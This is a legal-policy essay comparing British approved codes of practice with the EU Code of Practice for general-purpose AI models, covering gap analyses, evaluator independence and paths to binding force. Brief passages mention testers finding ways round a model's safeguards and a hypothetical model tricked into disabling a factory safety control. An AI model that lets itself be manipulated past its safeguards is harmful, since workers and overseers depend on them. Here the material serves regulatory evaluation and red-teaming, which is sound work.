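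Documents from before the accident helped the firm a great deal. The injured driver had signed for the written method and the updated risk assessments. He had also filled in two defect forms about a worn roof strap in the previous three weeks, good evidence that drivers knew how to report problems. The tribunal accepted a statement from the retired foreman who had made the ropes, whom HSE had never interviewed. It could do so because a tribunal decides whether the breach existed when the inspector served the notice, and may hear evidence that the inspector did not have.

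The method may still have had faults. Drivers recorded defects but not the checks that found nothing wrong, and a separate regulation requires employers to record the result of every inspection. The inspector had not cited that regulation, and the tribunal thought it would be unfair to add it so late. A better-prepared notice might have survived. The tribunal also called the passage on checks before use "guidance", so the firm may not have departed from the ACOP text itself.

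Sometimes the notice allows an alternative. Building, a construction magazine, describes a notice that required BT Fleet to provide mechanical aids for lifting tyres or use "any other equally effective means". HSE conceded that it was unreasonable to insist on the aids, and the tribunal accepted proper training and supervision instead. The case went on to the High Court in 2005, so the tribunal's decision may not have settled the matter.

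An employer can usually keep using its own method while it appeals, because the legislation set out in the Employment Tribunal's *TNT UK Ltd v Zahir Agha* suspends an improvement notice until the appeal ends. An appeal does not automatically suspend a prohibition notice, which an inspector uses to stop dangerous work.

Common industry practice is a weaker defence. Estates Gazette reports that a tribunal cancelled a prohibition notice against a roofing firm after finding its method reasonably safe and standard in the industry. The inspector challenged both findings, among others, and won the appeal. A firm that relies on common practice should also be able to show that the practice is safe.

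### Writing and filing a gap analysis

The European Commission's guidelines mention a gap analysis only as an example of how a provider outside the EU Code can explain how it complies, so providers do not have to produce one. The guidelines give little detail on what it should contain.

A list of differences would not be enough, because the provider has to show that it complies with the AI Act. For each relevant measure, a useful gap analysis would contain:

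- the duty in the Act that the measure supports;
- what the Code recommends and what that is meant to achieve;
- what the provider does instead, and who is responsible for it;
- the evidence that this meets the duty;
- any remaining weakness, and what the provider is doing about it;
- the events that would make the provider review its answer.

The last two items are similar to something the EU Code asks of signatories, whose reports on each model have to set out the conditions under which their reasons for releasing it would no longer hold. Both items are easy to leave out because they look like admissions, but a provider that claimed to have no weaknesses would probably get more questions, and would look worse if the AI Office found one.

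The provider sends its explanation to the AI Office. The guidelines do not specify a form, submission channel or deadline for a gap analysis, so the provider should ask the Office for a secure way to send confidential material.

A non-signatory could reasonably follow the timetable for signatories. A signatory normally gives the AI Office its report on a model by the time it places the model on the market. It may take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report and the Office considers that it is acting in good faith. A non-signatory could also discuss its method with the Office earlier, since the Office encourages informal cooperation during training.

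### Three kinds of departure

A provider that never signed has the most to explain, because it needs an answer for every duty that applies to it.

A signatory that leaves out a chapter, as xAI left out two, needs alternatives only for the duties that chapter supports. It should still check for overlaps, because the safety chapter's tenth commitment, on documentation, also refers to the Article 53 duty to keep technical documentation.

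A signatory that accepts a chapter but departs from one measure is in a less certain position. Some measures let the signatory choose its own method, and it still follows the Code if it does. Under other measures, choosing its own method would break a commitment, and the signatory would have to defend itself under the Act on that point.

### How much freedom the safety chapter allows

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) calls for "appropriate" measures in many places. It defines the word to cover best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods that go beyond it. Signatories therefore have considerable freedom wherever the chapter calls only for appropriate measures.

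Where the chapter gives a list as examples, a signatory can usually choose something else. But the chapter defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a signatory has to do everything on a list that follows that word.

| Type of measure | Example | Freedom to use another method |
|---|---|---|
| Gives examples | Safety mitigations, such as filtering a model's outputs or releasing it in stages | The signatory can choose other mitigations if they are appropriate |
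| Gives an objective and a way to achieve it | Security mitigations | The signatory can substitute its own if it achieves the same objective and justifies this to the AI Office |
| Describes an arrangement that is presumed to be enough | Responsibility for risk within the company | The signatory can organise itself differently but loses the presumption |
| Sets a rule with exceptions | Outside evaluation of a model | The signatory can depart from the rule only if an exception applies |

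Measure 6.2, on security, gives signatories the clearest right to substitute other measures for those listed. The chapter lists bug bounties, which reward members of the public for finding flaws, as a way of checking the integrity of network software. A signatory could pay specialist firms to search for flaws instead, but its report on the model would have to justify how this achieved the same objective.

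The chapter also calls for proportionality, so a signatory can match the depth of its assessment and paperwork to the risk, and need not repeat an assessment that is still valid. But in many cases the signatory is expected to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A signatory can therefore defend a shorter report on grounds of proportionality more easily than a weaker test.

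Another form of flexibility concerns "similarly safe or safer" models. A provider can rely on its assessment of an earlier model, the reference model, for a particular risk if

1. the reference model was on the market before the chapter came out, or has been through the full risk assessment and the AI Office has the report;
2. the provider knows enough about the reference model, and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable;
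3. the new model creates no materially different way for the harm to happen;
4. the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk;
5. no other known difference is likely to make the new model materially more dangerous.

This would suit a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. A laboratory's new flagship will seldom qualify because it is normally more capable than the last one. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

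The best argument for a general right to substitute comes from recital (f) in the chapter's introduction, which recognises that providers may achieve equal or better safety by more efficient means, and that such innovations should be considered for wider use. According to the chapter, its measures should also be interpreted in light of their purpose.

The Code's recitals probably do not give signatories a general right to replace a measure with something equally good. In EU legislation, a recital helps to interpret a rule but cannot create an exception to it, and it would be natural to read the Code the same way. The drafters also included an express right to substitute alternatives for the security mitigations, which they would hardly have needed if signatories could already do this for any measure.

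### Replacing outside evaluators with an internal team

Suppose a provider is about to release a systemic-risk model. It fears leaks, so it relies on its own staff to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks.

Under the safety chapter, qualified independent evaluators should test the model in addition to the provider's own team, with two exceptions. The first is for similarly safe or safer models. The second is for a signatory that looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint any. That signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

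A preference for internal staff fits neither exception. The provider cannot call its team independent, because Samwald and colleagues require an outside evaluator to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Fear of leaks is not a good reason for the preference either, since the chapter requires evaluators to have proper information security and protect confidential information.

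The chapter's treatment of security reviews strengthens this reading. The chapter calls for outside validation of security measures if internal expertise is inadequate. It sets no such condition for model evaluations, so the drafters seem to have wanted outside evaluators even where the internal team is excellent.

A signatory that used only its own team would therefore break its commitment, but it would not automatically break the AI Act. Article 55 does not specify who must test the model, and recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing". This gives a non-signatory a reasonable starting point for defending the use of only its own team.

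The provider's gap analysis might contain the following entry. The figures are invented.

| Part of the entry | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Legal duty | Article 55(1)(a): evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. |
| Measure in the EU Code | Appendix 3.5: independent external evaluators test the model in addition to the internal team. |
| Purpose | To find dangers that staff miss, and to prevent commercial pressure from influencing the results. |
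| Alternative | Twelve staff who did not build the model test it for 25 business days, including a version without safeguards. They report to the board's risk committee and send their full results directly to the AI Office. |
| Evidence | An outside firm and the internal team separately tested the previous model. The firm found 20 ways round its safeguards. The team found 18 of these and 7 others. |
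| Remaining weakness | The team missed two of the firm's findings, and its members are still employees. The provider has added tests for both findings and set a wider safety margin. |
| Review | After a serious incident, a change in the team's reporting line or a major increase in the model's capabilities. |

The AI Office would need documents to support this. The provider should be able to produce

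- the team's qualifications, which it could compare with those in the Code, such as three years' relevant experience;
- a test plan dated before the testing began;
- logs showing which versions of the model the team could use;
- all the results, including unfavourable ones, with samples of the model's answers;
- evidence that testers' pay and promotion do not depend on a quick release;
- minutes showing what managers did with the results.

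The comparison with the outside firm is the most valuable evidence, but it has limits. The team found 18 of the firm's 20 findings. With so few findings, a 95% confidence interval for the team's true success rate runs from about 68% to 99%. A new model may also have different kinds of weaknesses.

The comparison measures skill, but outside evaluators also provide independence. An internal team can find a serious problem but describe it mildly because the launch is next week. Sending the results directly to the AI Office reduces this risk, and it would also help to show that the team has delayed a release before. The provider could also have someone else plant a hidden flaw in a test version of the model to see whether the team finds and reports it.

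With evidence of this quality, a non-signatory would have a respectable case. The AI Office might still reply that outside testing has become part of the state of the art, and it asked developers about evaluators' access in August 2026. But the Commission promises in its guidelines to take into account that external evaluation is still developing and that its methods may initially be inconsistent. This should be more helpful to a provider that looked for suitable evaluators and found none than to one that never looked.

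### The same facts in a British court

Suppose HSE had approved a code with the same provision, to support the testing duty that section 6 of the 1974 Act places on manufacturers. Suppose also that the model counted as an article for use at work, which is debatable for software. A factory uses it to help run machinery, somebody tricks it into disabling a safety control, and a worker is injured. The case might proceed as follows:

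1. The prosecution proves that no outside evaluator tested the model. The gap analysis, if the company wrote one, admits this.
2. The court takes as proved the matter that the provision bears on, presumably that the company did not carry out the necessary testing.
3. The company tries to show, on the balance of probabilities, that its own testing was enough. It can point out that section 6 allows a manufacturer either to carry out the testing or to arrange it.
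4. If the prosecution also alleges that the model was not as safe as was reasonably practicable, the company has to prove under section 40 that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. It can raise the cost of outside testing here.

At the third step, the company would use the same evidence it would have sent to the AI Office. The gap analysis would therefore help the prosecution at the first step and the defence at the third.

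The main difference is that the court has hindsight. The AI Office can read the entry before anyone has been hurt, ask for another month of testing and take no further action. The court knows that the model failed and has to decide whether the company is guilty. The company would struggle to defend itself if the trick resembled one of the two findings its team had missed. Its defence would be stronger if experts agreed that outside evaluators would probably have missed the problem too.

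### Common failures

Companies often call an alternative "equally effective" without choosing a benchmark. The care home could compare the rate of positive samples before and after the change. The AI developer could compare its team's findings with an outsider's, since a model that passes its developer's own tests might still fail someone else's. Both should choose the measure before they see the results.

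Another common failure is writing the reasons afterwards. UNISON's *Basildon and Thurrock University Hospitals Foundation Trust ordered to pay fines* (2013) reports that the trust had to pay £350,000 in fines and costs after two patients died of Legionnaires' disease between 2007 and 2010 and six others caught it. According to BBC News' *Basildon Hospital 'failed patients' over legionella cases*, the court heard that later risk assessments may have been meant to minimise legal culpability rather than protect patients.

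A company can gather evidence late, as the haulier did with its foreman's statement, if the evidence is about what the company was already doing. Similarly, a signatory to the EU Code must keep track of its key decisions and its reasons for choosing a method, but need not put them in one file until the AI Office asks. The file will be much less convincing if all its documents are dated after the request.

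An alternative may also cover only part of what it replaces. The Basildon trust had cut its spending on chemical treatment and tried to kill the bacteria by superheating the hot pipes. The BBC reports that the heat could have encouraged the bacteria to multiply in the cold pipes alongside. The AI developer could make a similar mistake by providing a substitute for outside testing before release but not for outside evaluation afterwards. Measure 3.5 of the safety chapter also asks signatories to give outside evaluators free access to the model once it is on the market, so the gap analysis would need a separate entry for that access.

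## How far British approved codes became rules in practice

Every British employer has the same legal right as the haulier who defended its rope checks to use a method other than the one in an ACOP. But if hardly anyone uses that right, the code works as a rule whatever the 1974 Act provides. Four things would suggest that an optional code has hardened in this way:

- employers almost never use an alternative, or do not know that they may;
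- inspectors treat a departure from the code as a breach in itself;
- courts take the code's wording as the content of the legal duty;
- customers or insurers insist on the code, so that a firm which departs from it loses work or cover.

A high rate of compliance would not show that the codes had become rules in practice, because many firms would follow a good code even if they felt free to ignore it. No published survey seems to cover how often employers depart from ACOPs and why. The evidence comes mostly from official reviews, HSE's instructions to its inspectors and the arguments over HSE's attempts to withdraw some codes.

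### The reviews of 1994 and 1995

The Health and Safety Commission, which merged with HSE in 2008, reviewed all workplace safety law in 1994. It found that people generally did not understand the limited role of ACOPs. Businesses also widely believed, wrongly, that HSE's ordinary guidance imposed obligations on them. The Commission promised to re-examine the codes, including their practical value to industry, and consulted on their purpose in 1995. According to *Reclaiming health and safety for all* (Löfstedt, 2011), the Commission concluded that codes should still support legal duties in specific circumstances.

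Twenty years after the 1974 Act, the body in charge of the system thought that many employers mistakenly believed codes were compulsory. An employer who believes this will not look for an alternative. But employers made the same mistake about guidance, which has no special status in court, so the presumption in section 17 was probably not the main cause of the mistake.

### What Löfstedt heard in 2011

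Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management at King's College London, reviewed safety law for the government. He received more than 250 written responses and held over 30 meetings. HSE had 53 codes by then. People from many backgrounds told him the codes were a vital link between the general duties and HSE's guidance, but others found them too long, technical and complex. Some codes were also out of date.

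Readers could also find it hard to tell which parts of an HSE booklet were law, which were ACOP and which were guidance. HSE acknowledges that it mislabelled three paragraphs of guidance as ACOP in a booklet for employers and safety representatives published in October 2014. It corrected the online version in February 2015.

Business critics argued that codes like these made small firms do too much. The Law Society of Scotland's *Mending the safety net* describes the codes as defeating their own purpose by adding complexity and paperwork. Löfstedt had some sympathy with this criticism. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Approved Codes Of Practice* quotes him telling a briefing in January 2012, "Frankly, I don't understand it... And I'm a professor!" A small firm with no safety specialist might well follow such a document line by line, or pay a consultant to do so.

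SHP's *Stakeholders react to ‘curate’s egg’ Löfstedt review* reports that the Trades Union Congress objected to Löfstedt's remit because he had to look only at the burden on business, and not at the burden that failings in the system placed on people whose health had suffered.

Löfstedt thought firms went beyond the law mainly because they feared being sued or because consultants and other third parties encouraged unnecessary paperwork, rather than because of the codes. Many businesses felt they had to write a risk assessment for every hazard, which went beyond the relevant code's recommendation that the level of detail be proportionate to the risks. He also found relatively little robust independent research on the effects of safety regulation, so his findings on codes rest largely on what interested parties told him.

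### How HSE reduced the number of codes

Löfstedt recommended that HSE review all its codes, and HSE began consulting in July 2012. It had 52 codes at the time, according to Brightmine's *Health and Safety Executive consults on review of Approved Codes of Practice*. HSE proposed to revise, merge or withdraw 15 of them by the end of 2013, and to leave another 15 unchanged or make minor changes to them by the end of 2014. It also suggested limiting codes to 32 pages.

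The consultation received 413 responses, 37 from local government, according to Hartlepool Borough Council's *Finance and Corporate Services Health and Safety Consultative Group Portfolio Decision Schedule* (2013). Clyde & Co report that about 90% supported the proposed mergers and 71% supported splitting the legionella code into a short ACOP and separate technical guidance. But 70% opposed a page limit because they thought codes should be as long as they need to be.

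The UK government's *A final progress report on implementation of health and safety reforms* (2015) gives the results for 36 codes. The second-to-last row of this table covers the remaining codes, some of which were waiting for changes to the regulations they supported.

| Outcome by the end of 2014 | Codes before | Codes after |
|---|---|---|
| Revised and republished | 19 | 19 |
| Withdrawn completely | 8 | 0 |
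| Merged | 9 | 3 |
| Not yet dealt with | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 52 | 38 |

The number has fallen further since, but HSE does not seem to publish a running total. HSE's online list mixes codes with guidance, and in July 2026 it still included four codes on explosive atmospheres that HSE had merged into a fifth. HSE has replaced the construction code with guidance. Ten titles on the list concern mines, and most of those support regulations that the Mines Regulations 2014 replaced. Subtracting these 11 from 38 leaves 27, so probably 25 to 30 ACOPs are in force today.

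HSE wanted to withdraw its approved code (ACOP) on preventing accidents to children on farms, which it thought added little practical guidance. Of the 48 respondents with a clear view, 30 agreed. However, the trade journal Health and Safety Bulletin reports that HSE worried withdrawal "could send a dangerous (negative) message to the industry". Hartlepool's safety manager also worried that people would see the whole review as weakening the law. Withdrawing an optional document would look like weakening the law only if many people had been treating it as part of the law.

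### The withdrawal of the management code

The hardest argument was over L21, the ACOP for the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999. These regulations contain the general requirement to assess risks, so the code was relevant to almost every employer. HSE considered it too generic and proposed replacing it with more specific guidance. Clyde & Co report that 52% of respondents opposed this. The Institution of Occupational Safety and Health, the main professional body, started a petition to save the code. HSE's board hesitated in December 2012, but HSE withdrew L21 in 2013, causing what the Health and Safety Bulletin called "widespread consternation".

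The Office of Rail Regulation's *Consultation on proposals to review HSE’s ACOPs*, a letter to HSE, objected that L21 had been instrumental in creating the well-established test of a proper risk assessment. If so, the code had supplied the accepted meaning of "suitable and sufficient", which is about as close to becoming a rule as an optional code can get. But the letter gives a regulator's view of settled practice, not a court's ruling.

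The withdrawal of L21 changed the legal position less than the protests might suggest. Employers still had to assess their risks. Prosecutors lost the presumption under section 17, but they could still argue that an assessment was inadequate. A firm that had built its procedures on L21 had little reason to abandon them. Nobody seems to have measured whether risk assessments became worse or shorter after the withdrawal.

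### The dispute over the workplace code

HSE also revised L24, its code on ordinary workplace conditions such as cleaning, doors and washing facilities. HSE's *Revised guidance to protect the health, safety and welfare of workers* lists reducing the risk of over-compliance as one aim, but the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), which represents claimants' lawyers, thought the new draft would reduce protection.

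APIL's *Consultation on proposed new draft Approved Code of Practice* (2013) compares the old code with the new draft line by line. The old code recommended cleaning floors at least once a week and removing loose dirt daily where it accumulates. The draft recommended that workplaces be "regularly cleaned", which APIL pointed out could mean twice a year in some contexts. The draft also referred to maintaining equipment that could put workers at "serious risk", although the regulation has no such limit.

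APIL mainly argued that employers often read the code and not the regulation, so when a detail disappears from the code, they conclude that they no longer have to do it. APIL and the business critics both thought that employers treated codes as the law, but the critics wanted less text and APIL wanted more precise text. Neither offered figures to support this view of employers. APIL had an interest in precise codes, because they are useful evidence for claimants.

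APIL's own example shows the danger of relying on precise figures. In *Bassie v Merseyside*, an employee slipped on dust in a room at work and broke a kneecap. The employer had broken the regulations even though it cleaned the room once a week. An employer who treated the old code's "at least once a week" as its whole duty could therefore have lost despite cleaning on schedule.

APIL supported some reform. In *Consultation on proposals to review HSE’s Approved Codes of Practice (ACOPs)* (2012), it agreed that the codes had become disjointed after years of amendments, and asked for plain English and examples from decided cases. It saw no sense in a page limit.

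### What firms do with codes and guidance

Hartlepool Borough Council's safety manager found HSE's publications increasingly general and wanted managers across a very diverse organisation to apply the same standards, according to the council's papers. The council, a large employer, therefore agreed 17 short guides of its own with the trade unions, on subjects including legionella, work equipment and hazardous substances.

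Managers at Hartlepool council receive the council's guide as an instruction from their employer. The council can still legally use another method, but a manager who wants to do so has to persuade the safety department first. Many large organisations probably turn optional codes into internal rules in this way, without pressure from an inspector or a court.

The closest evidence to a survey concerns guidance rather than an ACOP. Many offices had their kettles and other portable appliances tested every year, which the law does not require. HSE estimated that this could be wasting up to £30 million a year, and in April 2012 it published new guidance to correct the belief that annual testing was required. In the follow-up evaluation, 42% of the businesses interviewed knew of the new guidance. Many of those had kept their old procedures because this was the easiest way to be sure that their appliances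 were safe. The government's summary does not give the number of businesses interviewed or the number that kept their old procedures.

This suggests that people can come to treat a practice as a rule even though it has no legal force, and can keep doing so after the regulator tries to relax it. For a small firm, a yearly test costs less than working out how often each appliance needs one. The same calculation would apply to many ACOP provisions. Departing from a code makes most sense for an organisation with specialists and a large potential saving.

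### How inspectors treat a departure

HSE's website describes ACOPs as setting out "preferred or recommended methods", but HSE's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)*, the framework its inspectors use for enforcement decisions, puts them in the same class as Acts and regulations. This is the highest class, called "defined" standards, and it consists of minimum standards. Published guidance normally falls one class lower, under "established" standards. The current version of the EMM dates from 2014, and HSE still described it as the latest in April 2026.

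For a safety risk, an inspector using the model

1. judges the actual risk from the way the employer is working;
2. works out the benchmark risk, which is what would remain if the employer met the relevant standard;
3. compares the two to find the "risk gap", which may be nominal, moderate, substantial or extreme;
4. combines the size of the gap with the authority of the standard to decide what enforcement to expect;
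5. adjusts the result for the employer's record and the public interest.

In HSE's example of unsafe dental X-rays, the regulations, the ACOP and guidance together set the benchmark, which includes warning devices. Suppose a dentist replaces a warning light with a switch that cuts off the X-ray machine when someone opens the door. If the switch protects people equally well, there is no risk gap and the inspector has no reason to act. If it protects them less well, the inspector is likely to respond more firmly because the missing precaution was in an ACOP and not just in guidance.

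On paper, inspectors do not treat departure from a code as a breach in itself, but the employer starts at a disadvantage because they measure its method against the result the code would achieve. Employers have less room for alternatives in paperwork. For most administrative duties, inspectors using the model do not assess a risk gap, but grade the employer's arrangements as absent, inadequate or having minor deficiencies. An employer that controls its risks well but has never carried out an assessment falls into the "absent" category, although HSE would not usually prosecute for that alone.

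HSE's fees add to the pressure. Since October 2012, HSE has charged firms for its time when an inspector believes they have materially broken the law. The average invoice up to September 2014 was £520, according to the UK government's final report. Firms queried 3% of invoices and formally disputed 0.1%. Inspectors may have been right nearly every time, but a firm with a good alternative to the code would also have little reason to assemble technical evidence to dispute a bill of that size.

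Most employers seldom meet an inspector. HSE cut its proactive inspections from 33,000 in 2010–11 to about 22,000 a year. Local authorities made 6,300 such visits in 2013–14, a fall of 95% in four years. For an ordinary shop or office, a consultant's advice or a customer's questionnaire probably matters more than HSE's enforcement model.

### Courts, customers and insurers

The courts have distinguished the codes from the legal duty more carefully than employers have. They use ACOPs to interpret regulations, as in *Broadfield*, but with the caution called for in *Ellis*. They have also required more of employers than the codes do. In *Allison v London Underground* (2008), Lady Justice Smith held that an employer must investigate the risks of its operations, with professional advice where necessary, and cannot limit its training to the risks it already knows about. APIL complained that the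 codes had failed to take account of decisions like this, which implies that the courts were not simply taking the duty from the codes.

The clearest example of customer pressure is in construction. The 2007 construction regulations required everyone with duties under them to be competent. Löfstedt found that this had led to a proliferation of accreditation schemes that were costly for small firms and of questionable benefit. The Safety Schemes in Procurement Forum, launched in 2009, tried to get the schemes to recognise one another. One of its aims was to adopt the core guidance on competence in the construction ACOP.

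Where clients used these accreditation schemes, builders had to meet the code to win contracts, even though it was optional. However, Löfstedt traced the problem to the competence requirement in the regulations, so the pressure to get accredited seems to have come more from the regulations than from the code, which supplied the criteria.

There is less evidence about insurers. Löfstedt heard that defendants were giving up contesting injury claims if any of the expected paperwork was missing, and that advisers told employers to keep many records in case of a claim. That would encourage a firm to produce every document a code mentions. This evidence does not show that insurers refuse to cover firms that depart from ACOPs.

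### How codes go out of date

The Robens committee had expected codes to be easier to change than regulations. In 2013, HSE was replacing a workplace code that it had mostly written in 1992. The code still gave 1 January 1996 as the deadline for existing workplaces to comply. APIL's comparison shows that it also referred to regulations on genetic manipulation and docks from the late 1980s.

The code on hazardous substances, which supports COSHH, had a faster but still slow revision. The previous edition dated from 2005. The new one went through these stages:

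- July to September 2012: HSE consulted on whether to revise the code. Of the 151 respondents with a view, 135 agreed.
- December 2012: HSE's board approved the plan.
- June to August 2013: HSE consulted on a draft.
- October 2013: the board was due to consider the responses and a final version.
- December 2013: HSE aimed to publish.

This comes to about 17 months for a revision that hardly anyone opposed. The law firm CMS's *Updated COSHH guidance published* confirms that the new edition came out. Part of the delay came from consulting twice, but the government reports that respondents in 2012 thought it more important to get the codes right than to change them quickly. Hartlepool's safety manager was worried that HSE planned to launch six consultations in May and June 2013, each lasting only 12 weeks.

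Sometimes a revised code is never published. Out-Law (2014) reported in September that HSE would revise its plan to replace the construction code with guidance. In March 2015, the government promised a new ACOP later that year. More than ten years later, HSE's list shows only guidance for the 2015 construction regulations.

The codes kept after the review are now getting old too. HSENI, Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, dates the current British code on quarries to 2013 and the one on pressure systems to 2014. An old code can still be correct, since the physics of a pressure vessel, for example, has not changed. The ionising radiation code has a 2018 edition, published after new regulations came in.

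HSE has mainly dealt with the problem by moving technical detail into guidance, as it did with legionella. The detail is then quicker to update, but section 17 no longer applies to it. The choice is harder for the EU Code because AI changes much faster than water systems do. The Code is due for review at least every two years, and a revision on the COSHH timetable would take up 17 of those 24 months.

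## How far the EU Code is becoming binding

British employers have had about fifty years to get used to approved codes. In December 2026 the EU Code was 17 months old, and the Commission had been able to enforce the underlying legal duties for only four months. Even so, some lawyers suspected from the start that the Code would not stay voluntary for long.

The Code could become binding in two ways. The EU could adopt a legal act that makes its content mandatory for every provider, or the Code could stay optional in law while officials, courts and companies come to treat it as the standard. The formal routes to such an act are more limited than many published accounts suggest, and the July 2026 amendments removed one of them.

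### The repealed power to give a code general validity

The original Article 56(6), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of practice*, let the Commission give a code "general validity" through an implementing act. Under the examination procedure, a committee of member states' representatives would have voted on the draft act. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 removed this power before the Commission had used it.

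The change began with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published that November to simplify the AI Act. In Recital 23, the Commission reasoned that the EU should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and on that ground it proposed to give up three of its own powers. These concerned codes for general-purpose models, codes on marking AI-generated content, and a template for monitoring high-risk systems after their release. The Commission explained the benefit of dropping the third power but gave no separate reason for dropping the two on codes.

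The European Parliament and Council supplied one in recital 41 of the final regulation. They reasoned that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity, so formal approval is not strictly necessary. They added that providers should be able to rely on any code the Commission has assessed as adequate. Lawyers had previously had to infer both points from the Act's wording. (The recital refers to Article 54(2) where it must mean Article 55(2), since Article 54 is about representatives of non-EU providers.)

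The repeal probably made less difference than it appears to. Formal approval would have given the EU Code more authority, but refusing to sign would probably have stayed lawful. The AI Act never defined "general validity", but the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, uses the same phrase for its codes of conduct, which *The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes as perhaps the closest precedent for the EU Code. Under the GDPR, general validity lets companies use a code throughout the EU but doesn't require them to join it. The AI Act also lets providers show alternative adequate means of compliance even where an approved code exists.

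Readers can easily find the old version of the law online. DATUREX's *Art. 56 AI Act* and The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.56* still describe the repealed power, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines predate the change. The consolidated text on EUR-Lex is the safest source.

### Whether the Commission can still impose common rules

The July 2026 amendments did not change Article 56(9), which gives the Commission a stronger power. The Commission may adopt common rules for implementing Articles 53 and 55 if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office assesses the code and deems it inadequate. These rules would bind every provider, including those that refused to sign the code.

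The first condition can no longer apply, because the drafters finished the Code in July 2025.

Lawyers could disagree about whether the deadline of 2 August 2025 applies to the second condition. Recital 117 suggests that it does, because it describes common rules as an option if a code is unfinished or "not deemed adequate" by the time the Act applies. In the article itself, however, the date appears only in the first condition, and a second "if" introduces the other. If the deadline applies only to the first condition, the Commission could find the Code inadequate in 2027 and replace it with common rules.

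The second reading seems better. The Commission has to keep evaluating codes regularly, and it would be odd if the summer of 2025 were its only chance to respond to a code that had become inadequate. On the other side, the same amending regulation contains a similar power, with no date, for codes on marking AI-generated content, and the legislators could have deleted the date from Article 56(9) too. But they were not revising that paragraph, so leaving the date in is weak evidence that they meant it as a limit.

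Article 3(47), quoted in an annotated copy of *Article 56*, defines references to the AI Office as references to the Commission. This defeats a more technical objection, that Article 56(9) refers to an assessment by the AI Office while the amended Article 56(6) gives this task to the Commission.

The Commission is unlikely to use the power soon. It would first have to declare that a code it endorsed in 2025 is inadequate, which would leave every signatory without the text it had relied on. It would also need enough support in the committee of member states.

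The rules would also be limited in content, because an implementing act can fill in the details of a duty but cannot create a new one. The Commission could probably turn the Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents into common rules, since they specify what "without undue delay" means. The measure on a healthy risk culture would be harder to convert, because it corresponds to no particular duty in Article 55.

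The power may matter most in negotiations over the next version of the Code. If the large laboratories rejected a stricter text, the Commission could remind them that it might write binding rules instead.

### Standards and common specifications

A harmonised standard could include the Code's content without making it compulsory. Unlike the Code, it would carry a presumption of conformity, though under Recital 117 the AI Office should first assess whether the standard is suitable.

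Article 40(2) of the AI Act tells the Commission to request standards for high-risk systems and, "as applicable", for the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. It had made no request for general-purpose models by May 2026, and nobody seems to have announced one since. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council added a further duty to request standards, but only to help companies that must meet both the high-risk rules and other EU product laws.

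A request would not produce a standard quickly. The Commission requested standards for the high-risk duties, and 38 months later, in July 2026, the EU postponed those duties partly because the standards were late. If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the work took only 38 months, the standard would arrive in March 2030, after the Code's second review, which is due by mid-2029.

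*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* explains why the work is slow. A standard needs tests that independent laboratories can repeat with similar results, but a model can give different answers to the same input, and evaluation methods are still immature. Drafters must also use a fixed vocabulary, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. They would therefore have to settle many questions that the Code leaves to each company by using the word "appropriate".

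Acceptable risk would be the hardest of these. The Code lets providers set their own criteria. A standard could do the same, but it would then mainly regulate paperwork, or it could set one threshold for everyone. The paper recommends that general standards define methods and leave thresholds to standards for particular sectors, such as medicine or rail. This does not suit general-purpose models well, because they belong to no single sector.

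If standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write common specifications under *Article 41*, and these carry the same presumption. It can do this only if it has already requested a standard, the request was refused or produced no acceptable standard, and it expects none within a reasonable period.

Common specifications would be considerably stricter than the Code, because a provider that did not follow them would have to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. This requirement is also stricter than section 17 of the 1974 Act, under which a British employer that departs from an ACOP has to meet only the legal duty.

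The Commission also has a narrower power over documentation. Annexes XI and XII of the AI Act list what a provider's technical documents must contain, and Article 53(6) allows the Commission to amend those lists as technology changes, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission could use this power to move items from the Code's documentation form into the annexes.

| Formal route | Position in December 2026 | Effect if used |
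|---|---|---|
| General validity | Repealed in July 2026 | None, as the power no longer exists |
| Common rules under Article 56(9) | Probably available if the Commission finds the Code inadequate | Binds every provider |
| Harmonised standard | No known request for general-purpose models | Optional, with a presumption of conformity |
| Common specifications | Unavailable until a request for a standard has failed | Presumption of conformity; a provider that departs must justify an equivalent solution |
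| Changes to Annexes XI and XII | Available | Binds every provider that owes the documentation duties |
| A new amending law | Possible at any time; the last one took about eight months from proposal to entry into force | Whatever the legislators decide |

### The code on disinformation

The EU has already given one voluntary code a firmer legal role. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed the first Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. According to *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, critics initially objected that it had no enforcement mechanism. A longer version with 44 commitments followed in 2022. In February 2025 the Commission and the national regulators endorsed that version as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, effective that July.

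Joining is still voluntary. The main difference is that auditors now check the largest platforms' commitments under the code as well as their legal duties. These platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must pay for an independent audit every year. Under recital 104 of the DSA, the Commission may also consider a platform's unexplained refusal of its invitation to join when it decides whether the platform has broken the law.

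Twitter, now X, tested this arrangement by leaving the code in May 2023. The Commission opened proceedings that December and fined X €120 million two years later. The fine was for the misleading design of X's blue check marks, its poor advertising archive and its barriers to researchers, all of which the DSA itself regulates. Leaving the code was not one of the infringements.

By contrast, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, told the Commission in January 2025 that the company would drop the code's fact-checking commitments before the code came under the DSA. Giving a voluntary code more legal weight may therefore lead companies to commit to less. The same could happen with the EU Code if signatories thought it was about to gain legal force, since they can withdraw at any time.

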